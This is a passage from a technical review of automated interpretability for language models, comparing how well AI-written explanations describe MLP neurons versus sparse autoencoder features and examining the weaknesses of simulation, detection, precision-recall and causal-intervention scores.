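The second step works because the correlation changes smoothly with *θ* when the simulated activations stay fixed, so its gradient shows how to adjust each weight. The adjusted direction responds to slightly different texts. GPT-4 then writes a new explanation for it, and the cycle repeats.

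For fixed simulated activations, the best direction is the one that linear regression would give:

$$\theta^* \propto \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, s)$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the neurons' activations. The second step therefore searches for the weighted sum of neurons that best predicts the simulator's output. Unlike the survey of GPT-2 XL, which fitted explanations to fixed neurons, this search also adjusts the unit to fit the explanation.

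Searching for a new direction can raise the score without improving the explanation. In the earlier example, a neuron that fires on "stop" only after "don't" scored 0.63 with the explanation "the word stop". The search would move towards a direction that fires on every "stop", and the score would approach 1 with the same explanation.

With 6,400 adjustable weights, a direction can also fit chance patterns in the texts. If the simulated activations were unrelated to the neurons, the best direction for *n* tokens would still account for about 6,400/*n* of their variance on average. With 64,000 tokens that is 10%, or a correlation of about 0.32. With 640 tokens, the number in one neuron's test, the fit would be perfect. Scoring on new texts removes this gain, but not the gain from fitting the unit to the explanation or to the simulator's tendencies.

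The average of 0.718 shows that layer 10 contains directions that GPT-4 can describe well, but GPT-2 XL may not use them. A layer carries information about the current word, so it probably contains a direction for most common words, whether or not later layers use those directions. Still, GPT-4 wrote and simulated the explanations behind both averages, so it could score highly in 2023 when the unit was easy enough.

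### Sparser activation functions

Bills and colleagues also trained models with different activation functions (the nonlinear function *f* in each neuron), including a sparse one that leaves fewer neurons active at each token. They list this among the changes that improved explanation scores.

A likely reason is that an explanation has fewer different texts to account for when the neuron is active less often. But sparsity alone does not produce neurons that each respond to one subject. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) report that neurons were still polysemantic in models they trained to have very sparse activations, in some cases with only one neuron active at a time.

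They explain this with a toy model. Suppose that four situations, A, B, C and D, are equally common, that only one can occur at a time, and that each has its own correct next token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off. If it fires only in A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is

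$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$$

If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is

$$\ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

Training favors the neuron that responds to two unrelated situations because it gives the lower loss. This result depends on the loss used for next-token prediction. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead reduces squared reconstruction error, and Bricken and colleagues argue that this loss need not favor combining unrelated situations.

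The activation function may also have contributed to the rise from 0.15 to 0.61, because Llama's neurons use two weighted sums and GPT-2 XL's use one. Arora and colleagues suggest that this design may let an MLP layer hold more features without becoming less sparse. To measure its effect on explanations, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in this design and score the explanations of both in the same way.

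### Neurons and residual-stream coordinates

SAE training uses neither explanations nor scores, so SAE features avoid the circularity of OpenAI's tuned directions. A separate problem is that some comparisons described as being between features and neurons do not use neurons.

Some comparisons use coordinates, the individual numbers in the residual stream vector, instead of neurons. Each neuron passes separately through a nonlinear function, which favors representing a subject in a single neuron. Coordinates don't pass through such a function, so a subject could just as well lie along any mixture of them. Outperforming coordinates is therefore an easier test for features than outperforming neurons.

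In their main comparison, Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 units per method from the residual stream of Pythia-70M on top-and-random sets. They compared the features of an SAE, which had twice as many features as the stream has coordinates, with the coordinates themselves, random directions, and the directions found by two standard methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) picks directions along which the activations vary most. Independent component analysis (ICA) picks directions whose activations are as independent of one another as possible.

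In the early layers, the features scored far higher than all the alternatives. By layer 4, ICA had caught up, and in the last layer the features had almost no advantage. The coordinates did no better than random directions, so they are a weak baseline.

Even in an early layer, the features were not all easy to explain. The first five in layer 1's arbitrary numbering had these scores:

| GPT-4's explanation | Score |
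|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The average of the five is 0.31, and the two best explanations are about a letter and a digit.

Cunningham and colleagues offer several reasons for the decline in later layers. The SAEs may work less well there, or the features may be more complex because they build on earlier ones. Some late features are also easier to describe by their effect on the output, but the explainer is given only what activates them. For example, one feature in the last layer is active inside parentheses and makes a closing parenthesis more likely. Language models also sometimes miss patterns that depend on the next or previous token.

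The researchers also checked whether the scoring favored SAE features because they are active only above a threshold, while a PCA direction is active about half the time. Limiting PCA and ICA to the same number of active directions per token as the SAE removed only a small part of the gap. The SAE features also scored higher on random test texts alone, especially in the early layers.

SAEs with fewer features than the layer has coordinates had average scores similar to those of larger SAEs, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately. A high average score therefore does not indicate how much of the layer an SAE's features cover.

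In a smaller experiment, Cunningham and colleagues did use MLP neurons as the baseline. Many features again scored higher than the neurons, but outside the early layers a large share of the features were dead (they never activated on any text). In an SAE with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half the features might be active enough to explain. The average score covers only the live features, so it does not reflect this failure.

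### Comparisons with MLP neurons

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, one of which responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs on the neurons' activations at 8 billion tokens and examined one set of 4,096 features in detail. The features scored higher than the neurons in both blinded human ratings and automated scoring. Because the features came from the neurons' own activations, this is one of the cleanest comparisons of the two. But a one-layer model can compute only fairly simple things, so its features may be unusually easy to describe.

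In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues repeated the comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They took 100 random features from an SAE with about a million features, and 100 random MLP neurons. Claude 3 Opus explained all of them and used the explanations to predict their activations on new texts. The features scored significantly higher on average. In a second test, Claude 3 Opus rated how well the texts that activate a unit fit its explanation, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match), and the features again did better. The researchers also looked through 50 features and 50 neurons themselves, and found that most of the neurons were active in several unrelated contexts.

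These features came from the residual stream in the middle of the model, not from an MLP layer, so the two groups differ in location as well as in kind. Because earlier MLP layers add their outputs to that stream, the SAE might have rediscovered individual neurons. Templeton and colleagues tested this by correlating a random set of features with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, even the closest neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so it accounted for at most 9% of the feature's variance.

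*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gap between features and neurons. The study used Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two open Google models, on short factual statements such as "The capital of Flanders is". GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanations and simulated the activations. Features from the residual stream after each MLP block averaged about 0.6, roughly four times the neurons' score, which implies about 0.15 for the neurons. Features from the MLP activations also scored about 0.6, so where the features were taken from does not explain the gap here.

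The selection of units might explain some of the gap between features and neurons. The researchers picked features that were strongly active on the facts, but found the neurons with a separate method for locating stored knowledge. A single fact can involve 20 or more neurons, and the many that are only weakly involved lower the neurons' average. When Chen and colleagues scored the most active units one by one, the features reached about 0.7 and the neurons stayed below 0.4, a gap closer to a factor of two than of four.

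The test was also small. Each unit's score is a correlation over six statements, three that activate it strongly and three chosen at random. If the true activations are 1, 0.8 and 0.6 for the first three and 0 for the others, a simulator that predicts 1 for the first three and 0 for the rest scores 0.96. A simulator can therefore score well by detecting the right kind of statement, without identifying the right token or the strength of the activation. This makes the absolute scores not comparable with those of the surveys.

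| Subject model and source of features | Baseline | Sample | Features compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, residual stream at each layer | Residual-stream coordinates | 150 units per method | Simulation scores far higher in early layers, almost equal in the last |
| One-layer transformer, MLP activations | Its MLP neurons | Set of 4,096 features, 512 neurons | Higher in blinded human ratings and automated scores |
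| Claude 3 Sonnet, middle of the residual stream | MLP neurons | 100 features, 100 neurons | Significantly higher simulation scores and better-fitting texts |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B, residual stream after each MLP block | MLP neurons linked to facts | Units active on a set of facts | About 0.6 against about 0.15 on a six-statement test |

### Llama's neurons on a broader test

A neuron in an MLP layer is active much more often than an SAE feature, and this difference alone could make it harder to explain. To reduce it, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* includes neurons made artificially sparse. At each token, the researchers kept only the 32 or 256 most active neurons and treated the rest as inactive. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and judged them, using 100 active and 100 inactive examples per unit. These are the median scores, where 0.5 is chance:

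| Unit | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE on the residual stream | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE on MLP outputs | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
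| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| SAE with random weights, never trained | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Randomly assigned explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 |

SAE features score higher than neurons in both models. Fuzzing allows known shortcuts based on the marked tokens, but detection uses no marks and shows a gap at least as large. The location of the SAE matters little, since features from MLP outputs score almost as high as features from the residual stream.

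Sparser neurons did slightly better, but even the top 32 are not as sparse as features. A Llama layer has 14,336 neurons, so an average neuron is in the top 32 on about 0.22% of tokens. The SAE for Llama has 262,000 features with fewer than 60 active at a time, so an average feature is active on at most about 0.023% of tokens. This tenfold difference could still account for some of the gap in scores between neurons and features.

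Explanations of the Llama neurons score barely higher than random explanations, and no higher than explanations of an untrained SAE's directions. But in the Transluce survey, explanations of neurons in the Instruct version of the same model averaged 0.61 on simulation. Transluce kept the best of many explanations for each side of a neuron and used a simulator trained for the task, but the most important difference between the studies may be the test texts. Transluce tested mostly on the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, while the later study drew its active examples equally from ten levels of activation.

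Suppose an explanation fits a neuron's strongest tenth of activations and nothing else, and the judge applies it perfectly. The judge accepts 10% of the active examples and rejects all the inactive ones, so the accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.10 + 1.00) = 0.55$$

A score of 0.55 equals the median fuzzing score of the Llama neurons. The same explanation would score very well on a test made up mainly of top texts. Other patterns could also produce 0.55, but this one fits the "Bible" neurons that Transluce found active on unrelated texts.

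Llama's neurons score lower than Gemma's on the broader test, which also weakens the idea that scores rose between the surveys because Llama's neurons are easier to explain. They may still be easier to explain than GPT-2 XL's at their strongest activations, which both surveys mainly tested.

### Features of random networks

If features score well because they capture what a model has learned, features of a network that has learned nothing should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of each trained model and of several random versions of it. One version used the model's weights from before training. Another replaced all the trained weights with random numbers that had the same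 average and spread. A third did the same but kept the trained tables that convert tokens to vectors and back.

Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 features from each SAE and judged the explanations by fuzzing. Heap and colleagues report the probability that the judge ranks an active example above an inactive one, which is 0.5 for guessing. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model fresh random vectors in place of its tokens, so that the same word had a different vector each time it appeared. The scores then fell almost to chance.

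The control suggests where the scores come from. A random network still turns the same word into similar vectors each time, so an SAE can find a direction for that word, and "the word cat" is then a correct explanation. To see whether this was happening, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

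where *p<sub>v</sub>* is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *v*. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of about 2.1. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features were more abstract. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise with depth.

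The explanations of the random networks' features may be perfectly accurate, but the experiment shows that a high average score doesn't establish that the SAE has found something the model learned. So some of the features' lead over neurons could come from directions for single words, which are easy to explain and exist even without training.

*Exploring OpenAI's Latent Directions* illustrates this with an informal test on GPT-2 small, comparing the top 25 neurons for a piece of text with the top 25 directions that OpenAI had learned from the model. Only four of the neurons matched words or concepts in the text, and most of those were also active on unrelated tokens. All 25 directions matched, 24 of them exactly, and the other responded to "insight" where the text had "insights". The directions are clearly easier to label, but features of a random network would also do well at matching individual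 words.

The effect depends on model size. In the smallest Pythia models, the random versions scored clearly lower than the trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had likewise found that automated scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues' SAEs had 64 features for each entry in the residual stream vector, so the SAEs for larger models had more features, perhaps enough for most words to have their own.

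Training the SAE seems to matter more for the score than training the transformer. In the study of Gemma and Llama, an SAE with random weights scored only 0.55 on fuzzing, while in another study trained SAEs scored well even on transformers with random weights. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and slightly different measures.

### What the features leave out

Neurons have one certain advantage over SAE features: together they contain everything their layer computes, while an SAE only approximates it. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so their features may miss up to 35%. Adding features does not automatically solve the problem. In the largest of the three SAEs, with 34 million features, about 65% of the features were dead, compared with 2% in the one with 1 million features.

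The missing part can also distort comparisons of what features and neurons do. Chen and colleagues found that removing the features most active on a fact lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 85%, almost twice as much as removing neurons did. To remove a feature, they replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature, so some of the fall could come from errors in the reconstruction. Removing a neuron adds no such error because it only requires setting the neuron to zero.

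It is possible to estimate roughly how much this advantage is worth. Suppose an SAE captures 65% of a layer's variance, its features have an average score of *f*, and errors in different explanations are unrelated. The explanations then account for about 0.65*f*² of the layer's variance. Neuron explanations with a score of *s* account for about *s*², so they cover the same amount when

$$s = \sqrt{0.65}\, f \approx 0.81 f$$

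If features score 0.6, neurons would need about 0.48 to match them. The neurons in the Gemma study scored about 0.15, so accounting for the missing variance would leave most of the gap. But in a layer where features and neurons score almost the same, the neurons would explain more.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues, who all work at Transluce, challenge the case for features from another side. They ask how many units it takes to reproduce a particular behavior. A circuit is a small set of units that does most of the work for a task. Their main task was subject–verb agreement, where Llama 3.1 8B has to prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". The measure *m* is the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit *C*, they fix every unit outside it at its average activation and calculate

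$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *M* is the whole model and ∅ is the model with all units fixed at their averages. Each *m* is an average over the test sentences. If the difference between the two verbs is 4 for the whole model, 3.6 for the circuit and 0 with everything fixed, faithfulness is 0.9. They also do the reverse, fixing the circuit and leaving the rest of the model alone. If the circuit is complete, the preference for the correct verb should then disappear.

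Earlier studies had found that circuits of features were much smaller than circuits of neurons. Arora and colleagues made two changes to how neuron circuits are found. First, they used the neurons' activations instead of the outputs of the MLP block. Each output is a sum over many neurons and, like a residual-stream coordinate, does not pass through its own nonlinear function. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, they estimated each neuron's contribution to the answer more accurately. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results, and the neuron circuits were as small as those made of SAE features.

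Neither test involves an explanation, so the result doesn't measure explanation accuracy. The neurons in a circuit keep their true activations, whether or not anyone can describe them. A neuron that responds to ten unrelated things can be part of a small and faithful circuit if only one of the ten matters for verb agreement. The test sentences follow four simple templates, so the other nine things might never appear. Neurons can therefore be as efficient as features for one task and still be much harder to explain across ordinary text.

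A second experiment did use explanations. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state that contains a given city, such as Dallas. They found 257 neurons with a large influence on the answer "Austin" and looked up their descriptions in the Transluce database. They picked 23 of these neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer in the expected way for five of the six. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state.

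One neuron, in layer 23, had a description about the word "is" in connection with state capitals. Across 50 questions about state capitals, changing the strength of this neuron alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. Some of the database's descriptions are therefore good enough to find neurons with a predictable effect. But the researchers selected 23 of 257 neurons based on their descriptions, so the experiment doesn't measure how accurate the average description is.

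### The case for staying with neurons

Transluce's reasons for using neurons are mostly drawbacks of SAEs. The part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct appears in a circuit as an uninterpretable error term. Features can also be unreliable in ways that aren't apparent from their explanations. A larger SAE may split one feature into several narrower ones, so the number of features for a subject depends on the SAE's size. A specific feature can absorb part of a general one. For example, a feature for American cities might stay inactive on "Dallas" because a separate Dallas feature covers it, and the explanation "American cities" would then be wrong about Dallas.

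Another reason is that neurons require no additional training, whereas researchers have to train an SAE for each layer they want to study and keep it in memory when they use it. They would also need extra computation to follow a model through its training, because the activations the SAE has to reconstruct keep changing. Arora and colleagues also expect newer models to have sparser MLP layers, particularly designs that send each token through only some of the layer's neurons. This could make neurons easier to work with, although Bricken and colleagues' experiments suggest that sparsity would not make each neuron respond to a single subject.

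These objections still apply even though SAE features score higher, because a feature can have an accurate explanation and still miss part of the computation. But neurons remain hard to explain. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret, and that both the descriptions and the methods for grouping neurons need to improve.

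## Tests of precision, recall and causal effect

An explanation with a high simulation score can still cover many texts that do not activate the neuron, or miss many that do. It can also describe activity that has no effect on the model's output. The first study to test for these failures used the best explanations from the GPT-2 XL survey.

### The best GPT-2 XL explanations

Huang and colleagues treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the explanation describes and nothing else. They tested this claim for 300 explanations with simulation scores of at least 0.8.

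An explanation like "years between 2000 and 2003" covers endlessly many expressions, including "the year before 2002", so the researchers approximated its meaning with a finite list. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or short phrases that fit each explanation and wrote a sentence containing each one. For a second set of sentences, the researchers searched a large corpus for expressions on which the neuron fires, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fit the explanation.

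Let *Q* be the set of tested expressions, *E* the set of expressions that fit the explanation, and *a(q)* the neuron's activation on expression *q*, taking the highest value if *q* has several tokens. The two measures are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\{q \in Q : q \in E,\ a(q) > 0\}|}{|\{q \in Q : q \in E\}|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\{q \in Q : q \in E,\ a(q) > 0\}|}{|\{q \in Q : a(q) > 0\}|}$$

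The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if both are high.

Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. On average, about a third of the expressions that fit an explanation did not activate its neuron, and half of the expressions that activated the neuron did not fit the explanation. F1 was zero when the researchers paired the explanations with random neurons, so the explanations do contain information about their own neurons.

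The explanation "days of the week" for one neuron has both kinds of error. The neuron also fires on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it tends not to fire on weekdays that do not follow "on". In a sample of 100 explanations that missed some of their neuron's firings, at least six neurons also fired on the opposite of what the explanation described, such as "above" for an explanation about "below". Most missed firings, however, were on unrelated subjects that made sense as a group, which suggests that these neurons are polysemantic.

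F1 was almost uncorrelated with the simulation score (−0.1). All 300 simulation scores lie between 0.8 and 1, and even two good measures of the same thing can correlate weakly over such a narrow range. Given this correlation, an explanation scoring 0.95 is no safer to rely on than one scoring 0.8, but we can't infer whether simulation scores can separate good explanations from bad ones over the full range.

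The test is strict in some ways. It counts any activation above zero as firing. Fitting a threshold for each neuron instead raised F1 only to 0.60, so faint activations explain little of the shortfall. The test also gives rare and common expressions equal weight. Suppose an explanation says that a neuron fires on color words, but the neuron fires on the ten most common ones and not on ten rare ones such as "magenta". The explanation's precision is then 0.5, although it would be right about most color words in ordinary text.

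Vague wording is another difficulty. More than 30% of the explanations in the 2023 survey contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear, for example, whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food. Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences from the test, and in a manual check they found more than 95% of the generated sentences valid. They suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language than in English.

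### How errors escape the simulation score

The five random texts in the GPT-2 XL test rarely reveal an uncommon mistake, as the example of "year 2000 and 2001" showed. The same formula shows how common a mistake has to be before the test is likely to catch it:

| Share of texts with the error | Chance that five random texts include one | Random texts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | About 3,000 |
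| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | About 300 |
| 1 in 10 | 41% | 29 |

Even an error that does turn up may lower the score only slightly. Suppose the neuron fires once in each of the five top texts, always with the same strength, and the simulator predicts all five firings correctly. If it also predicts one firing in the random texts that doesn't happen, the score drops from 1 to about √(5/6), or 0.91. Two such errors lower it to about 0.85, and three to about 0.79.

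Firings that an explanation fails to predict can go undetected in the same way. If a neuron fires at strength 10 on weekdays and at strength 8 on website names, its top texts may all be about weekdays. The explanation "days of the week" then gets a perfect score unless a website name appears in one of the five random texts.

Using only random texts would not help, because a small sample may not include any text that activates a rare unit, as Zhang and Wang note in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). Huang and colleagues avoid both problems by using both the explanation and the neuron's activity to find test cases.

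### Which scores pass basic checks

The two checks by Oikarinen and colleagues show how often common metrics notice such errors. Deleting half of the correct labels imitates an explanation that is too narrow, and adding wrong ones imitates one that is too broad. A metric passed if its score dropped noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in both checks, on real neurons and on idealized ones. These are the results for real neurons, averaged over several vision and language models:

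| Metric | Dropped when explanation was too narrow | Dropped when explanation was too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, random texts | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top-and-random texts | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Precision alone | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Recall alone | 98.7% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |

A top-and-random test oversamples texts on which the neuron fires, so its score is closer to recall and often fails to penalize broad explanations. Oikarinen and colleagues say this is why Huang and colleagues found low F1 for explanations with high simulation scores. The Llama survey used an even larger share of top texts, so the same weakness probably affects it at least as much.

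Balanced accuracy, the usual measure for detection and fuzzing, can similarly hide low precision when units fire rarely. Suppose a unit fires on one text in 1,000, and an explanation covers all of these texts plus an equal number of others. Its precision is 0.5, but the judge accepts every active text and rejects 99.9% of the inactive ones, so balanced accuracy is 0.9995. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents detection as a measure of both precision and recall because it includes inactive texts, but a test with 100 random inactive texts per unit would usually miss this error.

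In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons with known functions, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier, to test how well each metric ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones. A perfect score was 1. The correlation metric scored 0.88 on random texts, the highest of any metric, but only 0.66 on top-and-random texts.

Tests on newly generated sentences tend to favor explanations that are too narrow. If a neuron fires on the name of any weekday and the explanation is "Wednesday", every sentence written to fit the explanation will activate the neuron. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes tests on generated sentences as complementary to the standard ones. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend combining them with a measure of recall on existing text, as Huang and colleagues did.

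### Swapping a neuron's value between prompts

Even an explanation with perfect precision and recall would not show that the model uses the neuron. The ablation score of Bills and colleagues measures how well simulated activations preserve the model's output in general. Huang and colleagues asked, more specifically, whether the neuron carries the concept in its explanation to the output.

To test a neuron whose explanation is "years", the researchers use pairs of prompts such as "The year after 2000 is", which GPT-2 XL completes with 2001, and "The year after 2023 is", which it completes with 2024. They record the neuron's activation on the first prompt and substitute that value when they run the second. If the neuron encodes the year, the model should now answer 2001. The score is the share of prompt pairs for which the output changes as expected.

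The tests covered six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, which appear in about 27% of the survey's explanations. Each concept had two tasks that GPT-2 XL could solve, such as naming a country's capital, and each task had 256 pairs of prompts. Huang and colleagues swapped neurons in groups, which they chose in three ways: by GPT-4's explanations and their scores, by how selectively the neurons fired on the relevant words in the test prompts, and at random.

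On most tasks, the groups of neurons chosen by explanation had no more effect than random groups. They had more effect than random groups only for numbers, and still far less than the groups chosen by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that fired most selectively accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

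### Whether one neuron is too small a unit

A single neuron may be too small a unit to change an output. A GPT-2 XL layer has 6,400 neurons, and if hundreds of them together represent a concept, the rest can compensate when one is swapped. The failure of single swaps is therefore weak evidence against an explanation, and Huang and colleagues conclude that individual neurons are probably not the best unit for studying causal effects.

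But this reply does not account for the results with groups. Groups of neurons chosen by activation did change the output, so the layer contained enough of the right neurons, and choosing by explanation did not find them. For someone editing a model, choosing neurons by their explanations would have worked about as well as choosing them at random.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the explanations, because the activation method chose its neurons using the test prompts, while GPT-4 had seen only a few excerpts of general text. Some concepts also appear in few explanations. For example, time expressions appear in 0.3% of explanations, or about 19 neurons per layer on average, so a larger group has to include neurons with other explanations. GPT-4's task was also to describe what activates a neuron, not what the neuron does. The result is strong evidence against using these explanations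 to control GPT-2 XL, but weaker evidence that they describe its activations badly.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found a single neuron that could switch the model's answer to questions about state capitals.

### Explanations that use the effect on the output

Some units are easier to describe by what they do than by what activates them. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, one SAE feature of Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words to do with reputation, but has no simple description in terms of input. The study scores explanations of such effects with

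$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{text with intervention})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{text without})\big]$$

where *z* is the explanation and *p* is the probability that a scoring model assigns to it after reading text from the subject model. *S* is positive if changing the feature makes the explanation more likely. Comparisons have to use interventions of equal strength, because a very strong one can force the model to repeat the same words, which would be trivially easy to describe.

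Gur-Arieh and colleagues used two methods to explain a unit from its effect on the model's output. The first multiplies the vector that the unit adds to the residual stream by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into a score for each token. This shows which tokens the unit directly makes more or less likely, without running the model on any text. The second sets the unit to a high value on 32 random prompts and records which token scores change most. In both cases, GPT-4o-mini summarizes the resulting list of tokens.

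To test whether an explanation matches a unit's effect, the researchers strengthened the unit and had the model continue three short openings such as "I think". They did the same with two other random units. A judge then read the explanation and chose which of the three sets of texts it fit, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

Explanations based on exemplars did better on what activates a unit, and those based on output did better on its effect, often by a wide margin. The database explanations from the Llama survey followed the same pattern. These are the shares of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons that passed the input test, in which newly written sentences had to activate the neuron more than neutral ones:

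| Source of the explanation | Passed the input test |
|---|---|
| Transluce database | 89.8% |
| Exemplars and token changes combined | 87.2% |
| Exemplars | 85.6% |
| Token changes | 74.0% |
| Directly promoted tokens | 71.2% |

Combining input-based and output-based evidence generally gave the best results across the two tests. For example, one feature is active in sentences about business and competition, and strengthening it makes the model write about war. Together these suggest expressions like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone. In a sample of 100 SAE features whose explanations had passed both tests, the input-based and output-based explanations were similar for 41. For another 46, the output-based explanation added a second aspect or a more general idea.

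Output-based explanations can also cover features that have no exemplars. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts for 1,850 SAE features that had never been active in Neuronpedia's data, using the tokens each feature promotes. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream but only 9% of those from MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts consisted of a start marker and a single token, so they don't show that the features activate in ordinary text.

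### Bad explanations and bad units

A low score can mean that the explanation is wrong or that the unit has no short description. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, try to tell these cases apart with four measures:

- **Clarity** compares the unit's activations on sentences written to fit the explanation with its activations on ordinary text.
- **Responsiveness** makes the same comparison using only existing text, which a language model sorts by whether it fits the explanation.
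- **Purity** measures how much of the unit's strongest activity is on texts that fit the explanation.
- **Faithfulness** measures how far changing the unit can make the model write about the subject of the explanation.

The first two use the formula

$$G = |\,2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1\,|$$

where *P(a<sub>c</sub> > a<sub>n</sub>)* is the probability that a random text that fits the explanation activates the unit more than a random one that does not. Purity is the average precision, which goes down the list of texts from the strongest activation and averages the share of fitting texts at each point where another one appears. Despite this name, purity is closer to what Huang and colleagues call recall, because it starts from the unit's activity and asks how much of it the explanation covers.

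A unit can have high responsiveness and low purity. Suppose five of 500 texts fit the explanation, and they rank 10th, 20th, 30th, 40th and 50th by activation. They activate the unit more strongly than almost all the other texts do, so responsiveness is 0.89. But 45 of the top 50 texts don't fit the explanation, so purity is only 0.10. The explanation either is too narrow or describes only one of the subjects that activate a polysemantic unit.

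The opposite pattern points to an imprecise explanation. For example, one feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its explanation is just "belt". Clarity is low because most new sentences about belts do not activate the feature. Responsiveness and purity are high because the texts that activate the feature contain the word.

In layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, neurons and SAE features had different weaknesses:

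| | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

The features' higher purity fits the view that they are less polysemantic than neurons. Their lower clarity suggests that explanations of narrow units need more exact wording, since a slightly wrong phrase may not activate the units at all.

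The gap in faithfulness is harder to interpret. Puri and colleagues multiplied each neuron's current activation by up to 50 in either direction, which changes little if the neuron is barely active. For features, they scaled the highest activation found in the data, so they may have changed the features' activations much more. The measure also misses neurons that suppress a subject.

### Tests of the fine-tuned Llama explanations

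As of December 2026, no published test of the Transluce explanations appears to measure precision and recall as Huang and colleagues did. The closest is an experiment by Puri and colleagues on 1,000 random neurons from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

Many of the explanations had high simulation scores but low purity. The top 10% by simulation score had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and worse purity. Puri and colleagues attribute this to training the explainer on descriptions chosen for their simulation scores.

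For neuron 5,183, the database explanation describes names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna" and has a simulation score of 0.77. Such names do activate the neuron, but the explanation's purity is close to zero because the neuron also responds to the word "is" in certain contexts and to some patterns in computer code. Puri and colleagues' own explanation, about the word "is", had much higher purity but lower clarity and responsiveness, and it also covers only part of what the neuron does.

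Puri and colleagues' explanations of the same neurons had much higher purity and responsiveness and slightly lower clarity, so polysemantic neurons cannot be the only reason for the database explanations' low purity. The database explanations themselves, or the way the test handles them, must also contribute.

The test favors the new explanations. Puri and colleagues wrote them from the same collection of text they used for testing, and had adjusted their prompt using the four measures. The Transluce explanations came from chatbot conversations and web pages. How the test handled negative activations could also affect the results. Each Transluce explanation covers only one sign, but Puri and colleagues selected test texts by the largest activation of either sign. If they also ranked the texts this way, a perfect explanation of one sign would have a purity of only about 0.5 for a neuron with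 equally strong positive and negative activations.

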